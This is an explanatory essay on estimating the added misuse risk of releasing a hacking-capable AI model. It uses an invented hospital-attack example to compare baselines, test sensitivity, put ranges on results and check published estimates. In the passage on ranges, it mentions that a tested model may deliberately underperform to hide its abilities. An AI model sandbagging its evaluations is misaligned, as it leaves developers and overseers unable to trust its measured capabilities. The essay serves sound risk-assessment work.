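Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a new closed model that is good at hacking. It is worried about criminals shutting down a hospital's computers. If it releases the model with its planned safeguards, it expects 20 attempts a year, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, which gives 0.60 expected successes a year, or about one every 20 months. The developer has decided not to release any model that adds more than 0.20 successes a year. All the figures in this example are invented.

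### One release, four baselines

| Baseline (invented figures) | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes | Added by the release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.50 | Reject |
| AI of 2023 | 11 | 1.2% | 0.13 | 0.47 | Reject |
| The best open-weight model | 18 | 2.5% | 0.45 | 0.15 | Accept |
| An equally capable rival | 20 | 3% | 0.60 | 0 | Accept |

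The model and its safeguards are the same in every row, so the verdict changes only because the baseline does. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) advises its analysts to settle questions like the choice of baseline early, because they can profoundly affect the results. Whittington, who commented on the US government's rules for benefit-cost analysis, thinks analysts should routinely use several baselines, partly so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they want.

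If most attackers could and would download the open-weight model, that row is the best estimate for this release. Cancelling the release would then prevent 0.15 successful attacks a year, not 0.50. Of the 0.15, 0.10 comes from a higher success rate on 20 attempts, and 0.05 comes from two attempts that nobody would have made without the new model.

If the rival's safeguards stopped every attacker, the attackers would use the open-weight model, and the release would add 0.15 instead of the zero in the bottom row.

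The internet baseline is a poor test of a single release here. The open-weight model already adds 0.35 successes over the internet alone, so a new model that only matched it would fail the test, even though blocking the new model would save nobody.

### How long the difference lasts

The figure of 0.15 is a yearly rate, and it applies only until somebody publishes an open-weight model as good as the new one. If that takes six months, the release adds

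0.15 × 6 ÷ 12 = 0.075 successes in total

If open-weight models improve steadily over those six months instead of catching up all at once, the average gap is half as large and the total is about 0.04. If they do catch up all at once, but after the four to seven months that British government testers found for hacking, the total would be between 0.05 and 0.09.

The difference from the internet alone doesn't shrink in this way. A year after the release, attackers will still succeed at least 0.50 more times a year than they would with only the internet, but by then their success rate would be the same even if this one model had been cancelled.

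### Which assumption controls the verdict

To find out which inputs matter most, the developer can change them one at a time. The results below use the open-weight baseline and assume that no better open-weight model comes out within the year.

| Input (invented figures) | Estimate | Plausible range | Successes added | The release fails if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the new model | 20 | 18 to 26 | 0.09 to 0.33 | 22 or more |
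| Success rate with the new model | 3% | 2.7% to 3.5% | 0.09 to 0.25 | Above 3.25% |
| Attempts with the open-weight model | 18 | 15 to 20 | 0.23 to 0.10 | Below 16 |
| Success rate with the open-weight model | 2.5% | 2% to 3% | 0.24 to 0.06 | Below about 2.2% |
| Attempts in both worlds | 20 and 18 | Half to double | 0.08 to 0.30 | More than a third higher |

Any of the five could reverse the verdict. The release passes because 0.60 and 0.45 are close together, so a small error in either makes a large difference to the gap. The rejection under the internet baseline is much harder to overturn, because the success rate with the new model would have to be 1.5 per cent or less, half the estimate.

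The fragile comparison, between success rates of 2.5 and 3 per cent, is also the harder one to measure. By the usual formula for uplift trials, researchers would need about 16,800 people per arm to detect that difference, compared with about 770 to detect a rise from 1 to 3 per cent. No trial can measure the number of attempts, and the conclusion could reverse if that number were only a third higher than expected.

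Changing one input at a time can also hide a problem. With 21 attempts instead of 20, the release adds 0.18 successes and passes. With a success rate of 3.2 per cent instead of 3, it adds 0.19 and passes, but with both changes it adds 0.22 and fails.

Righetti found a much larger effect of this kind in his bioterrorism estimate. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only science graduates' success rate rose, and below 33,000 when only the share who would try rose to one in a million. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000.

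The uncertainty in a real estimate may come from several assumptions rather than one. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty in their cyber estimates, so learning one of them exactly would still have left the total uncertain.

### Putting a range on the result

Suppose the developer thinks that the number of attempts in both worlds could be half or double its estimates, and that the success rate with the new model could be 2.7 or 3.5 per cent. It gives each original estimate a 50 per cent chance and each higher or lower value a 25 per cent chance.

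| Successes added over the open-weight model (invented figures) | 2.7% succeed | 3% succeed | 3.5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many attempts | 0.045 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Attempts as estimated | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Twice as many attempts | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If the two inputs are unrelated, the average is 0.18 and there is a 31 per cent chance that the true figure is above 0.20. The release passes if the developer applies its limit to the average, but fails if the developer wants to be 90 per cent sure of staying within the limit. A developer should choose between these tests when it sets the limit.

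If the number of attempts were instead always high when the success rate was high, and low when it was low, the average would be 0.21 and the release would fail that test too. But if open-weight models caught up in six months, every figure would halve and only the highest, 0.25, would exceed the limit.

With the same uncertainties, the release adds between 0.22 and 1.20 successes compared with the internet alone, and between 0.204 and 1.14 compared with the AI of 2023. It fails in all nine cases under both baselines, so uncertainty about these inputs doesn't affect whether it passes, though it matters a lot under one other baseline.

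Ranges like these leave out the chance that the developer tested its model badly. Testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out what it can do, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that if analysts included this possibility, it would outweigh every other input. The error partly cancels when comparing the model with the open-weight model if the developer tests both equally badly.

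### How to report the estimate

A reader first needs the absolute risk, which here is 0.60 successful attacks a year. At an invented figure of $50 million per attack, that is $30 million a year. The report should then compare the release with at least one pre-AI and one post-AI baseline, and give the benefit against the same baselines.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Harm added per year | Benefit added per year | Net |
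|---|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | $25 million | $40 million | +$15 million |
| AI of 2023 | $23 million | $36 million | +$13 million |
| The best open-weight model | $7.5 million | $5 million | −$2.5 million |
| An equally capable rival | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the first two rows, the release exceeds the limit on added harm but has a net benefit. In the open-weight row, it stays within the limit but has a net loss. A developer could make this release look good or bad by publishing only one row and one test. If open-weight models catch up in six months, the harm and benefit in the open-weight row both halve, leaving a smaller net loss.

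The developer can also use the table to see what would make the release worthwhile. If better safeguards cut the success rate with the new model to 2.7 per cent, the harm added over the open-weight model would fall to $4.5 million, just below the benefit. That assumes the safeguards cost little and don't hinder ordinary customers.

The report should give the evidence for each input, including how weak it is. In this invented case, that might be:

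- Attempts with the internet alone: police and hospital records, which miss attacks that nobody noticed.
- Attempts with each AI model: the judgement of six experts, who disagreed by a factor of four.
- Success with the internet alone and with the new model: a randomised trial of two steps of the attack, with expert estimates for the rest.
- Success with the open-weight model: a guess based on benchmark scores, with no trial.
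- Damage: insurance claims, which include no very large attack.

The entry for the open-weight model should be improved first, because the verdict depends on it and little evidence supports it.

Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, but not to give figures for both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. Developers could usefully report changes in their baselines too, because a company that switches its baseline from the AI of 2023 to the latest open-weight model can report a large fall in marginal risk when nothing has become safer.

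Anthropic also asks outside reviewers whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks and where they disagree with it. Readers can more easily assess the risks and find where they disagree if they can change the numbers themselves, so Righetti put an interactive version of his model online.

### Checking someone else's estimate

Redoing the arithmetic is worthwhile even for a careful report. Righetti's full table of inputs has a row for the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", with 67 per cent for biologists with doctorates and 26 per cent for everyone else. Using the figures that way in his AI scenario gives a 2.7 per cent chance of an epidemic each year, but the table gives 1.05 per cent. If the figures are instead the shares who are not stopped, the answer is about 1.1 per cent. Righetti calls the same input a success rate in a footnote, so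 the label is probably backwards. This doesn't change his headline result, but someone who took the label literally would misjudge how much the police and other defences reduce the risk.

An analyst who uses the damage from a typical event can miss more than half of the expected harm, because the largest events raise the average. Righetti found that most of his sources imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

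Many published evaluations contain no estimate to check. Tse and colleagues note that most still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that testers should ask how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm.

Evidence can also be out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, its tools or how it is released, so a reader should check that the results come from the version people will use.

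The checklist below covers the most common faults. The last column shows what each would do to the invented hospital example.

| Fault | Sign in the text | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed baseline | "Low marginal risk" or "no uplift", without "compared with" | The figure could be anything from 0 to 0.50 |
| An alternative few attackers can use | The baseline is a willing expert or a rival's closed model, with no estimate of how many attackers could use it | If half the attackers had only the internet instead of the open-weight model, the release would add 0.33, not 0.15 |
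| Attempts held fixed | The same number of attacks with and without the model | With 10 attempts in both worlds, the release adds 0.20 over the internet alone, not 0.50, and passes |
| A null result read as safety | "No significant difference", with no confidence interval | A trial with 76 people per arm would nearly always miss a rise from 1 to 3 per cent |
| Different baselines for risk and benefit | Time saved compared with working without AI, next to risk compared with other models | A net gain of $32.5 million instead of a loss of $2.5 million |
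| No dates | A lead that lasts forever, or an unreleased model treated as available | 0.15 every year, or nothing, instead of 0.075 in total |
| A test score in place of harm | Benchmark results, but no number of attackers and no damage | No estimate of harm at all |
| Weak testing | Short tests, no tools, or refusals counted as inability | If the true success rate were 4 per cent, the release would add 0.35 |
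| No range | A single figure, often with several decimal places | 0.15 instead of 0.045 to 0.50 |
| Typical damage used as the average | "A typical attack costs", with no mention of rare disasters | If one success in a hundred cost $5 billion, average damage would double |
| No total | The increase in risk, but not the level | 0.15 without the 0.60 |
| A baseline that moves | Each release compared only with the one before | Four releases that each added 0.15 would all pass, and would raise the total from 0.45 to 1.05 |
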